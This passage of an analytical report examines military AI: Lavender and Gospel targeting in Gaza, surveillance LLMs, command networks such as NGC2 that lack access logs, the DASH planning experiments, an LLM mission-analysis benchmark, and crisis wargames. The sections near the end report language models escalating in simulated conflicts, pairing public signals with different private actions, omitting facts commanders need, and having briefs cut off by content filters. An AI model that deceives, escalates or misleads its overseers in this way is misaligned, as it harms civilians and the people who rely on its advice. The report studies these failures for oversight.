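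The checkers' method for deciding which identifications were correct matters more than the sample size, but nobody has published it. Affiliation with Hamas is a wider category than membership of its military wing, and a check that relied on the same records as the software could have repeated the software's mistakes. With a sample of 300 people, chance alone would move the result by only three or four percentage points in either direction.

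### The military's denial and the later accounts

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this. Their statement, published in full by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), describes Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". The IDF said that Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and that they use no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. They also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition, and that commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm separately for each strike. In a later public account, the IDF (2024) presented their data tools as a way to make military activity more precise.

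The military's denial that it uses prediction is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 talk, in which the speaker described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something that uses the same technology. The military may be distinguishing a database from the model that adds scores to it, but that distinction makes little difference to a person who receives a high score.

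The rest of the statement is easier to reconcile with the officers' accounts, because it largely sets out what directives require, while the officers described what they did. Officers could have spent 20 seconds checking a voice even while a directive required them to examine every target independently, if commanders relaxed the directive or decided that such a check satisfied it.

The Post's investigation supports parts of both accounts. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, who said that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the targeting centre early in the war, and that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. Even three minutes is nine times as long as B. described.

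The same investigation found that commanders had weakened the checks. Before the war, two pieces of intelligence from human sources had to support a Lavender prediction. According to two people, the military cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at certain times, they only had to confirm that the target was male. This matches B.'s account, though the sources for both are anonymous and could overlap.

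Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's article in a footnote to their 2026 paper and conclude that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". They also think that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. The claim about confidence levels is well supported, but the one about review times is too strong. The Post's report makes it unlikely that seconds-long reviews were standard everywhere, but it gives good reason to think that they happened. Practice probably varied with the unit, the week and the rank of the target.

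As a rough estimate, if half of the 300 soldiers vetted people for eight hours a day, they had 1,200 hours a day between them. Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or about a sixth of one day's work. Reviewing each person for an hour would take about a month. One officer defended the short reviews by saying that a junior militant was not worth the time and that he was willing to accept the machine's margin of error.

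Senior commanders would also have had difficulty catching mistakes. An analyst could view the information behind a prediction, but former officials told the Post that reports for senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One former official doubted that the reports' writers always knew. The commanders therefore could not single out algorithmic findings for closer review.

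Unit 8200 had lost some of the skills it needed for that kind of check. Before the war, it had cut Arabic specialists and hired engineers. By October 2023, engineers and other technical staff made up 60% of its workforce. An internal audit found that some of its Arabic-language software missed important slang. For instance, Hamas operatives often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software could not tell these coded conversations from ones about fruit.

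AP (2025) reviewed internal company information and found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the week leading up to the Hamas attack. The data the military stored on Microsoft's servers doubled by July 2024 to more than 13.6 petabytes. These figures show that its use of commercial AI grew rapidly, but not how much of that use was for targeting or whether Gospel or Lavender depended on it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but notes that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

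### Deference, model error and permissive rules

Writers on Gaza often combine three explanations for the civilian deaths: officers deferred to the AI systems, the systems were wrong, and commanders allowed strikes that would kill many civilians. All three may have contributed, but they need different remedies.

The limit on civilian deaths is the best-supported of the four figures in Abraham's report. Kingsley (2024) reported in the New York Times article *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* that an order issued at 1pm on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. The reporting team interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. According to Country News, which summarised the investigation, more than 25 of them had helped to select or vet targets. Country News also reported that the military acknowledged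 changing its rules of engagement but said its forces had followed the law.

The new limit departed sharply from past practice. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told the Post that the accepted ratio in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant. An American general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State told a defence magazine that his forces typically allowed no civilian deaths for a low-level commander. The order came roughly two weeks before the army reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists automatically, so those lists cannot explain why commanders relaxed the rule.

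A hypothetical example shows how much the rules can matter even when the software is fairly accurate. Suppose an army strikes 100 flagged men at home, 10 of whom are civilians, and each strike kills five other civilians. In total, 510 civilians die. A perfect classifier would have removed the 10 wrong names, leaving 90 strikes that killed 450 civilians. With the original classifier and a rule that allowed only one other civilian death per strike, the toll would be at most 110.

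The example leaves out that software can identify the people to whom a permissive rule applies. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior fighters before the war and did not know who they were. The Post reports that the military turned to Gospel to keep up the pace of bombing when its target bank ran low. Without these systems, the army might have had far fewer homes to strike under the new rule, or it might have chosen targets by cruder methods. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) treats this as an open question, but argues that faster target production erodes the restraint that limited capacity once imposed.

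The software could misidentify a person or miscount the civilians nearby, and a miscount would make any limit on civilian deaths unreliable. Abraham's sources described a program that took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had left. If half had left, the program counted five people in a house that had held ten, even if three displaced families had since moved in.

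A soldier described a similar method to the Post. His unit estimated how many people remained in a district from the phones that connected to a nearby tower, then divided by the normal population. A building showed green if the result was 25% or less, and could then be referred to a commander for a decision. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery was dead. For example, if a district normally held 10,000 people and the unit counted 2,000, the result would be 20% and its buildings would show green. If another 2,000 people there had no working phone, the true figure would be 40%.

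Deference is the hardest of the three to establish. B. said he trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which suggests confidence in the software. But an officer who checks only a target's sex because the procedure requires nothing more is following orders rather than showing automation bias. Any over-reliance may have been among the commanders who dropped the other checks based on one sample. Shereshevsky warns that scholars often assert automation bias in targeting without empirical evidence, and an experiment he ran with two colleagues found no evidence of it.

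Investigators could use military records to distinguish between the three explanations. To measure model error, they would establish who the people flagged at each threshold were, using sources the software had not used. To find deference, they would look for cases in which a reviewer approved a strike despite having contrary information or time to get it. Comparing officers ordered to check fully with those ordered to check only the target's sex would be especially useful. If both groups accepted wrong names equally often, the short procedure would not be the main problem.

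The effect of the rules may be the easiest to isolate, because they changed during the war. B. said the limit on civilian deaths in a strike on a junior fighter fell from 15 to five after about a week, and that commanders later raised it again. Investigators could compare civilian deaths per strike before and after each change while holding the threshold and the type of target constant. They would also need to compare these strikes with strikes made under the same limit on targets that analysts found without Lavender.

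Some of the evidence investigators would need may not exist. Abraham's sources said that, to save time, the army stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior targets marked by AI, so they often did not know how many civilians had died or whether the strike had killed the intended man. The New York Times also found that the military routinely failed to review civilian harm after strikes. Investigators of those strikes would have to reconstruct the deaths from hospital records, families and the names of the dead, then match them to targeting files that only the military holds.

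## AI in military communications and command networks

Gospel and Lavender both drew on intercepted communications. More generally, armed forces use machine learning to process intercepted messages, run their own networks, and decide which information reaches which user or ally. Mistakes in these uses often happen before anyone proposes a target or a plan, and the people they mislead may see only a finished translation or map.

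### Reading intercepted messages

Before an officer reads an intercepted call, software has usually turned the speech into text, translated it and made it searchable. An LLM can then summarise many calls or answer questions about them. Each step works on the output of the one before. If the software transcribes one name as another, the translation may still read well, but a search will link the call to the wrong person.

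+972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 joint investigation with Local Call and The Guardian, reports that Israel's Unit 8200 already used small language models to classify material, transcribe spoken Arabic, translate it into Hebrew and search for keywords. The unit was also building an LLM similar to ChatGPT. One source said the model's training data came to 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from surveillance of Palestinians under Israeli military rule. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and it was unclear whether the army had deployed it.

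The unit wanted its own model because existing ones could process standard Arabic, used in news and official documents, but not spoken dialects. The Jerusalem Post adds that the training covered Lebanese dialects as well as Palestinian Arabic. Everyday speech rarely appears online, so even a call asking someone to come outside a school was useful for training. Such material might help with slang, which some of the unit's earlier software had missed. But Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the army was using the private conversations of people suspected of no crime to build a tool that could later help cast suspicion on them.

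An officer's ability to catch an error depends partly on the model's answer. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project as reservists, said that an officer could ask such a model whether two people had ever met. If the answer is yes, the officer can ask for the calls behind it and have an Arabic speaker listen to them. A "no" is much harder to check, because it may mean that the two people never met, that the unit didn't intercept the relevant call, or that the software transcribed it wrongly.

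These losses add up even when each tool works fairly well. If the software transcribes 95% of the relevant calls correctly, translates 95% of those correctly, and finds 90% of those translations in a search, about 81 of every 100 relevant calls would reach the officer in usable form.

An Arabic linguist with the recording is the person most likely to notice a bad translation, but +972's sources said that commanders in the West Bank can now read translated intelligence without knowing Arabic or going through Unit 8200's language centres. A commander who reads only the Hebrew cannot hear that a threat was a joke, and the caller, who knows it was, may never get a chance to explain. Several sources said that a vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, a renewable six-month term without charge or trial, based on undisclosed evidence.

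The sources worried more about the number of arrests the tools made possible than about accuracy. One described a model that looks for words suggesting "troublemaking", and said a division commander sometimes simply wants 100 arrests a month. Better translation would do little to protect people from a quota like that. The sources are anonymous, and the army did not answer specific questions. It said professionals lead a rigorous process to ensure its intelligence is accurate, but gave no error rates.

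### Running a force's own network

A military network has to keep working while an enemy jams its radios, tries to locate them and tries to break in. Machine learning can help choose frequencies by predicting from recent interference which channels will stay clear. It can also route traffic by estimating which links will hold and which messages should go first when capacity is short. Software can help detect intrusions by learning normal patterns of activity and flagging anything that departs from them.

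A radio operator will soon notice if the software picks a jammed frequency, but may not notice if it picks a working one that the enemy can use to locate the transmitter. Routing errors can also be hard to spot, because they may show up only as delay. If drone video fills a link and delays a report of an enemy vehicle by ten minutes, a vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour will be five kilometres from its position on the map. An officer would have to check the time of the report to realise this.

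Intrusion detection can raise false alarms or miss attacks. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes a test of a new US Army command system in which monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it. Investigators then had to work out whether someone had compromised the application. It is unclear what the investigators found, or whether the tools used machine learning.

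If a false alarm cuts off an application, any soldiers using it will notice immediately. A missed intrusion can last for months, because an intruder who wants to stay will try to keep everything looking normal. Commanders therefore see the harm from false alarms much more directly than the harm from missed attacks, which may tempt them to make the detector less sensitive.

### Deciding who receives what

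A network also has to keep some information from some of its users. Maven has a tool for sharing information with allies, called machine-assisted disclosure. CSIS, which reviewed unpublished Palantir documents, describes it as a central portal where staff track disclosure policy and process requests. The tool includes a policy library that uses an LLM, and it automatically sends releasable material to partner networks. CSIS expects that automating even part of this slow process could greatly speed up sharing. CSIS gives no error rates, and it is unclear how closely a person has to check an item before it is sent.

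Suppose a Polish unit asks for American intelligence about missile launchers near its route. If the tool releases too much, the report may reveal how the United States got the information. The agency that collected it might discover this from the release records, or later, when the source stops producing. If the tool wrongly withholds the report, the Polish unit's map will show no launchers. American officers see the launchers on their own map and may assume that their allies do too.

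Disclosure officers are more likely to get into trouble for a leak than for an omission nobody notices, so they have a reason to withhold information. An LLM could help by finding a rule that permits release. But it could also convincingly cite an outdated or irrelevant rule against release, and an officer already inclined to refuse would have little reason to check it.

### CJADC2 and the missing framework

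The Pentagon wants to use Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) to share data across services and allies on a much larger scale. The effort began in 2019 under a slightly different name, and the Pentagon's 2025 budget request included more than $1.4 billion for it. CJADC2 is a concept meant to guide many separate purchases, so no single system has that name.

*Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that CJADC2 is supposed to replace "swivel chair" analysis, in which analysts read several displays and enter the data by hand into another system. The original aim was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely consider this unrealistic and unhelpful. In October 2024 the team coordinating CJADC2 set out 12 functions instead, including tracking targets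 continuously, sharing data with allies and generating courses of action.

GAO's main criticism was that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide spending or measure progress. The services and combatant commands were building their own systems, and officials at several commands could not explain how their work contributed to CJADC2. Useful results did not spread widely. In one experiment, the Pentagon connected two large data systems so that planners could immediately see whether a proposed operation would run into supply problems. Previously, they combined information from separate documents and slides.

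Some of the obstacles come mostly from classification markings and agreements between allies, not from software. Staff can mark a report NOFORN, which closes it to everyone outside the United States, and the marking is difficult to change even if it was too strict. If Australia and Japan each have a data-sharing agreement with the United States but not with each other, the Pentagon cannot put them in the same data-sharing environment. A disclosure tool can apply these rules faster, but only governments can change them. GAO found that officials did not know of anyone working to solve over-classification or several other serious problems.

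The Pentagon accepted two of GAO's three recommendations and partly accepted the third, which called for a framework, arguing that its process for managing groups of related programmes could serve the same purpose. GAO replied that this process, once mature, could largely address its concern if it included clear guidance and a way to track progress. Until then, the Pentagon will find it hard to tell whether connecting more data improves commanders' decisions.

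### The Army's prototype

The US Army is building a network of this kind, called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes its four layers and the money the Army requested for each. The last column in the table below gives hypothetical examples of how a fault in each layer might look to a soldier.

| Layer | Purpose | Requested for 2026 | What a fault might look like |
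|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Maps and other tools for users | $215 million | A wrong symbol in one tool |
| Data | A common source of data for all applications | $140 million | The same wrong entry in every tool |
| Infrastructure | Computers, storage and cloud services | $1,211 million | A device that slows down or stops |
| Transport | Radios and satellite links | $1,742 million | Reports that arrive late or not at all |

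About 89% of the request was for infrastructure and transport. The data layer cost the least, but a mistake there could spread furthest. When applications keep separate databases, two screens may show different information, which gives a soldier a reason to ask why, but when they share a source, a wrong entry will look the same on every screen.

The Army had two companies build competing software prototypes. Anduril, a defence technology company, worked with the 4th Infantry Division, and Lockheed Martin worked with the 25th. Anduril, whose partners included Palantir and Microsoft, said it had a working prototype in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract.

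### The memo of September 2025

On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed an internal memo calling for the Army to treat the NGC2 prototype as "very high risk". Breaking Defense first reported the memo. According to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need, and the system kept no log of what users did.

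The platform also hosted applications from other companies that had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code. Three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that the Army had not yet assessed, so it is unclear how many were serious.

These faults made each other worse. An enemy who took over one account could potentially read everything on the platform because access was open, and the Army might never find out what the intruder had read or altered because there was no log. Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, quotes Chiulli's explanation that there seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

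The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, who supervised Chiulli, said the memo was part of a process for ranking and reducing vulnerabilities. Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot" and said the concerns had been addressed in normal development. Both replies are plausible, since the memo was a month old by then and armed forces test prototypes partly to find such faults. But access control and logging are basic features, and they are usually harder to add after soldiers start using a system than to include from the start. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. This does not establish whether the other applications were secure or whether the combined system limited what users could see.

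By August 2026, Army officials were describing much stricter checks. They told Axios that every application went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews, and that the Army had excluded vendors that could not meet its security requirements. Army Cyber Command had also run cyber defence assessments alongside the tests. These measures most directly address the complaint about unassessed software. The automatic quarantine suggests that the Army can now also monitor how applications behave. Public accounts give less detail on whether the Army records what each user does or limits users to the data they need.

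### From two divisions to a corps

The programme has grown quickly since the memo. According to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (2026), Anduril's version ran on more than 2,500 devices with 40 applications in a May 2026 exercise in Colorado, under simulated cyber and electromagnetic attack. This test was useful because an Army evaluation of an exercise in January and February had found that the communications links were resilient but had not been fully stressed.

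In June the Army chose Anduril over Lockheed Martin to lead work on the common data layer. A large test followed in the Mojave Desert in July. Leaders called it a success, although the hardware performed so poorly in the heat that soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water, according to *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026). Connection problems temporarily cut some soldiers off from parts of the platform, and others kept maps on whiteboards while they learned to use their tablets. Whiteboards are slow to update, but they work when the network fails, and soldiers can compare them with the tablets.

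Anduril's new contract starts at $162.8 million and could reach $1.8 billion. It begins with I Corps, whose units in the Pacific may be thousands of miles apart. The Army is also paying nine companies $93.6 million over a year to build more applications, according to Military Times' *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026). The memo's concern about third-party software therefore matters more, because each new application is more code to check and keep updated.

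The Army tentatively plans to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of September 2032, but GAO found that the Army had neither a detailed schedule nor an estimate of the full cost. Equipping the 4th Infantry Division alone cost more than $1 billion. At that price, 11 divisions would cost over $11 billion, excluding the corps and upkeep. The actual total could differ a lot because armoured divisions cost more to equip than airborne ones. *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the head of the formation fielding the system also said its timing depends on available resources.

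### Why oversight needs logs

Without logs, nobody can reliably reconstruct what a person knew when making a decision. Suppose a patrol drives into a minefield an hour after another unit reported it. The report may never have reached the patrol's network, or an access rule may have hidden it from the patrol leader. Software may have ranked it too low to display, or the leader may have seen it and driven on. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and only the last suggests that the leader made a bad decision.

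Investigators in the Vincennes inquiry could correct the crew's mistaken memories because the ship had recorded its own data. If a network keeps no such record, investigators have to rely mostly on people who may be mistaken or have a reason to protect themselves.

A useful log of a decision-support system would record where each piece of data came from, when it arrived, which version of a model processed it, and what the model produced. It would also record what each user could see, what they opened, and what they approved or changed. Access records can protect users as well as incriminate them, because an officer blamed for ignoring a warning could show that it never appeared on their screen.

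Logs are also needed to measure automation bias in real use. Even a good log cannot show whether an officer who had a report open for four seconds understood it. An intruder who can edit the log can hide an attack, so the force needs to keep copies that ordinary accounts cannot change. Where battlefield connections are poor, devices would also have to store their records and send them later.

### Delta and planted reports

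Ukraine's wartime command network, Delta, pools battlefield sensor data. Kahn and colleagues do not describe it as recommending strikes, but a shared map can still influence decisions. For example, if a symbol for enemy armour appears beside a village, an artillery officer may treat it as a possible target.

A shared map also gives an enemy a reason to plant false reports. If someone uses a captured tablet to report three tanks in the village and two other units pass the report on, the map will seem to have three sources. Software that counts matching reports would then rate the sighting as more reliable, although only the person with the tablet claimed to see the tanks. A decoy tank could cause a similar mistake without the enemy gaining access to the network, because an honest observer would report it.

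To catch the false report, staff would need to trace all three entries to the same device and look for evidence from elsewhere, such as a recent drone image. They would then have to remove the entry from every map that had copied it and warn anyone who had acted on it. Any network that pools reports will therefore need a record of where each one came from. Ukraine has good reason to keep its methods secret, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well Delta catches and corrects false reports.

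### What a commander does not see

Missing information makes errors of omission easy because it is harder to notice than a planted report, which a person can at least see on the map and question. An empty stretch of road looks the same whether a drone found nothing there or no drone looked. The road can also appear empty because a report is late, a model's confidence fell below the display threshold, or the commander's account does not have permission to see the information.

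Some information never gets into the network. During the July test in the Mojave, Lawrence reports, soldiers used new drones that were not connected to NGC2. Anything those drones detected would have reached the shared map only if someone passed it on by another route. CSET studied how AI could help with ammunition resupply and the planning of air missions, and found that access to data was a bigger obstacle than software. Individual units held much of the necessary data, often in PowerPoint slides or in spreadsheets that only one unit used. If a battery's spreadsheet never reaches the system, a badly designed tool might show no shortage when the battery is nearly out of shells.

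Connections between databases can also fail. In May 2026, the Department of War (DoW) Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, warned that inaccurate and incomplete data could lead to misinformed decisions. Its recommendations included validation checks for all systems and automatic notices to system owners when an interface between systems fails. These notices allow owners to repair the connection, but the commander also needs to know about the failure because the map may be missing reports until the repair is done.

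Designers could show some gaps by shading areas that no sensor has covered recently and displaying the age of each report. The map could also include a notice that some reports are withheld, with the name of someone cleared to review them. This would sometimes be unsafe, because revealing that a secret report exists can expose its source. In those cases, a person with wider access could compare the commander's map with the full one before an important decision and say whether anything missing would change the decision.

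## AI systems that draft plans for commanders

Once a staff knows where its own forces and the enemy are, it plans what to do next. In US joint doctrine, this starts with mission analysis, in which officers read the orders and intelligence and set out the tasks, limits, assumptions and risks. They then draft several courses of action, compare them and present them to the commander. Software can now do some of this work in seconds, but a plan is much harder to check than a label on an image.

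### How software builds a course of action

Planning software needs much the same material as a human staff: the commander's intent, intelligence about the enemy, a list of available forces, and data on what each weapon or aircraft can do. COA-GPT, a research system, accepts this material as text or images and adds military doctrine to the instructions it gives an LLM. According to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), the system returns courses of action within seconds.

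Henley explains in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the US Air Force divides the work among several tools. If an enemy radar threatens a planned flight, for example, the first tool lists possible responses, such as destroying the radar, jamming it or flying around it. The second ranks the aircraft, missiles or jammers best suited to each response. The third takes the highest-ranked pairing, adds the support it would need, such as refuelling or an escort, and then does the same for the next pairing.

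Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reports that two such tools ranked their options by the situation and the commander's intent. To do this, software has to turn the intent into something it can compare. For example, plan A might take 20 minutes with a 10% risk of losing an aircraft, and plan B 60 minutes with a 2% risk. If each minute adds one penalty point and each percentage point of risk adds three, plan A ranks first with 50 points to plan B's 66. If each percentage point of risk adds six, plan B ranks first with 72 points to plan A's 80. A commander who asks for speed "without undue risk" leaves the choice between these weights to someone else.

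A staff usually compares options by working through how the enemy might respond to each one, then judging them on criteria such as speed, risk and use of supplies. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) reports that researchers have proposed AI wargaming tools for this step too. If the tools that draft and compare the plans both underestimate the range of an enemy missile, the comparison will favour a plan that sends aircraft too close to it.

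### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The best-known tests of such tools are the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each round, software teams spend about two weeks building tools for battle managers, the officers and enlisted personnel who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The battle managers then use the tools in a simulated battle in Las Vegas. In May 2026, a larger round called MASH combined the tools from the first three rounds into one sequence. The table gives the Air Force's own figures.

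| Round | Task | Speed and quantity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | List possible actions | Decisions seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions; errors "on par" with people |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Under 10 seconds; 30 times as many options | Accuracy "on par" with people |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97% of the best tool's options viable, against 48% of people's |
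| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Faster decisions; analysis unfinished | No figure |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes a sensible basic design for DASH 1. American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario without assistance, then through a similar one with tools built by four companies and a military coding team. However, the crews had practised on the first scenario before they used the tools, so some of the improvement may have come from experience. A second group that did both scenarios without the tools would have shown how much.

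Accounts of DASH 2 disagree about the quality of the software's plans. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the team behind the experiments, said that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced 10 in about eight seconds, but that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the errors were subtle. Claude's example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a weapon with an infrared sensor that the software proposed for use in cloudy weather.

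Both accounts could be true if the human plans were often flawed as well. The official article does not give the human accuracy rate, so "on par" could mean that both did well or that both did poorly. It does report that a single change to one tool's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% were valid, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones.

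The DASH 3 result looks much stronger. Six companies and a military team supplied the tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's options were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the options that people drafted. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team behind the experiments, said that nobody observed hallucinations, which are false statements that a model invents.

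Ohlund also listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the participants outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also covered areas such as electronic warfare and protecting a drifting Navy ship. The participants worked under time pressure with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data and networks. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people forgot parts of it. The developers of the winning tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so their software could use them.

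The comparison also compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best human crew, or the average tool with the average crew. The share of viable options is an odd measure of planning, because a commander carries out only one plan. If a crew drafts three options and each has an independent 48% chance of being viable, the chance that at least one is viable is 86%. A more useful measure would be how often the commander chooses a sound plan, with and without the software.

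The official account does not identify who judged the DASH 3 options or describe the standard they used. It also leaves doubt about whether the tools still have the weakness the general described a few months earlier, choosing an infrared weapon under cloud. Henley explains that the simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced events such as airfield closures by hand, and quotes Ohlund as saying that weather was not a primary focus. Yet SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* describes weather as a key focus, citing Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the experiment. Announcing closures by hand may test how a crew adapts, but it is a weak test of whether a tool will repeat the weapon error.

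The 2026 rounds have added complexity but little public evidence on quality. During MASH, one captain said his team completed five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier. Airmen and Space Force personnel evaluated the tools with the developers sitting behind them. This probably helped improve the software quickly, but it was not an independent assessment. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that early trends showed much faster decisions but that the analysis was continuing. Henley's September 2026 article, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes a further DASH round in which the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. This is a useful test because a plan can become unlawful or unauthorised while the staff is still reviewing it. The article gives no figures for speed or quality.

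The experiments are good evidence that software can draft options faster than people, but not that it is ready for use in war. Ohlund said that none of the DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces could carry out.

### What language models leave out

The benchmark *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026) tested 20 LLMs on mission analysis, the step before this one. Each model had to write briefs of up to 3,000 words on ten fictional crises, using ten to twelve documents per crisis, some of them incomplete or contradictory. Military planning experts wrote 1,257 requirements covering what a good brief should contain and which mistakes it should avoid.

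The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across 16 models in the main comparison, briefs met 58% of the positive requirements when one document stated the answer, 49% when the model had to combine several facts, and 33% when it had to make a planning judgement. The models were good at repeating the limits higher command had set, but much worse at identifying what the commander still needed to find out and which decisions lay ahead.

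About six in ten failures to meet a positive requirement were outright omissions. In a scenario about Cuba, for instance, a table in the documents listed seven partner governments. Claude Opus 5 cited the table three times but referred to the governments only as "willing regional partners". The phrase is accurate, but a planner would need to know which governments to ask for permission to use an airfield.

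The briefs also contained between three and five of the mistakes the experts had listed, about two of them critical. One such mistake was presenting an unconfirmed report as fact. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest of these mistakes but ranked fifth for including what the experts wanted. A staff that tested models only for false statements could therefore choose one that leaves out more than other models do.

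Content filters also cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs mid-sentence, including every brief for one of the crises. A staff would at least notice this failure, but might then have to start the analysis again with less time.

The benchmark cannot show whether the models are better or worse than people, because no human planners wrote briefs for comparison. Another LLM, GPT-5.6, graded the briefs. On a sample, its verdicts matched the majority view of four trained planners 78% of the time, excluding items on which the planners split evenly. The 62% is also not comparable with the 97% from DASH 3, because the Air Force measured whether the options were viable, while Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured whether the analysis covered what a staff needed. A workable plan can still rest on an analysis that missed a better target, a political limit or a likely enemy response.

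### Why a plan is hard to check

There is no single correct plan to compare a draft with, and experts disagree even on much smaller questions. When the four planners graded 190 individual items from the briefs, they split two against two on 26 of them. They would probably agree less often about which of two complete plans was better.

The fluency of LLMs also makes weak plans harder to spot. A tired human planner may leave gaps or notes that show where the work is weak, but an LLM can fill in every required section even when one rests on a guess. Similarly, someone who knew the sensor and the forecast could have spotted the mistake with the infrared weapon in DASH 2, but the plan would have looked normal to anyone else.

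Options that a reviewer never sees are even harder to judge. Two of the companies in DASH 2 produced about 300 solutions per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours for one problem, so in practice officers read only the few that the software ranks highest. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that when a human is "on the loop", the computer sorts, prioritises and sequences the recommendations and the person makes some final decisions. By then, the software may already have removed the best option, and the commander cannot easily tell.

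A staff could reduce this risk by writing down its own first ideas before opening the software's list. It could also ask which options the software rejected and why, and which assumption would change the ranking if it were wrong. These steps take time, which the software is meant to save, but they seem worthwhile when a decision can wait an hour.

The same difficulty applies to general chatbots, which more military staff can now use. In 2025, a senior Pentagon official said fewer than 50,000 of three million personnel used AI in their work, The War Zone reported. The Pentagon has since introduced GenAI.mil, a chatbot service for its workforce, and Executive Gov reported that OpenAI would launch ChatGPT on it in July 2026. Telling users to verify a chatbot's output works fairly well for a quotation or a date, which they can look up. To verify a draft plan, they would also have to look for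 omissions, which may take nearly as long as doing the analysis themselves.

### Language models in simulated crises

Some researchers have studied the advice itself by putting LLMs in charge of countries in simulated crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two early studies, both from 2024, with worrying results. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models were more aggressive and very sensitive to the scenario's wording. Companies have since replaced those models several times, so the findings are mainly useful as history.

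Payne's own study had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ranged from surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to full nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and informed only the affected side.

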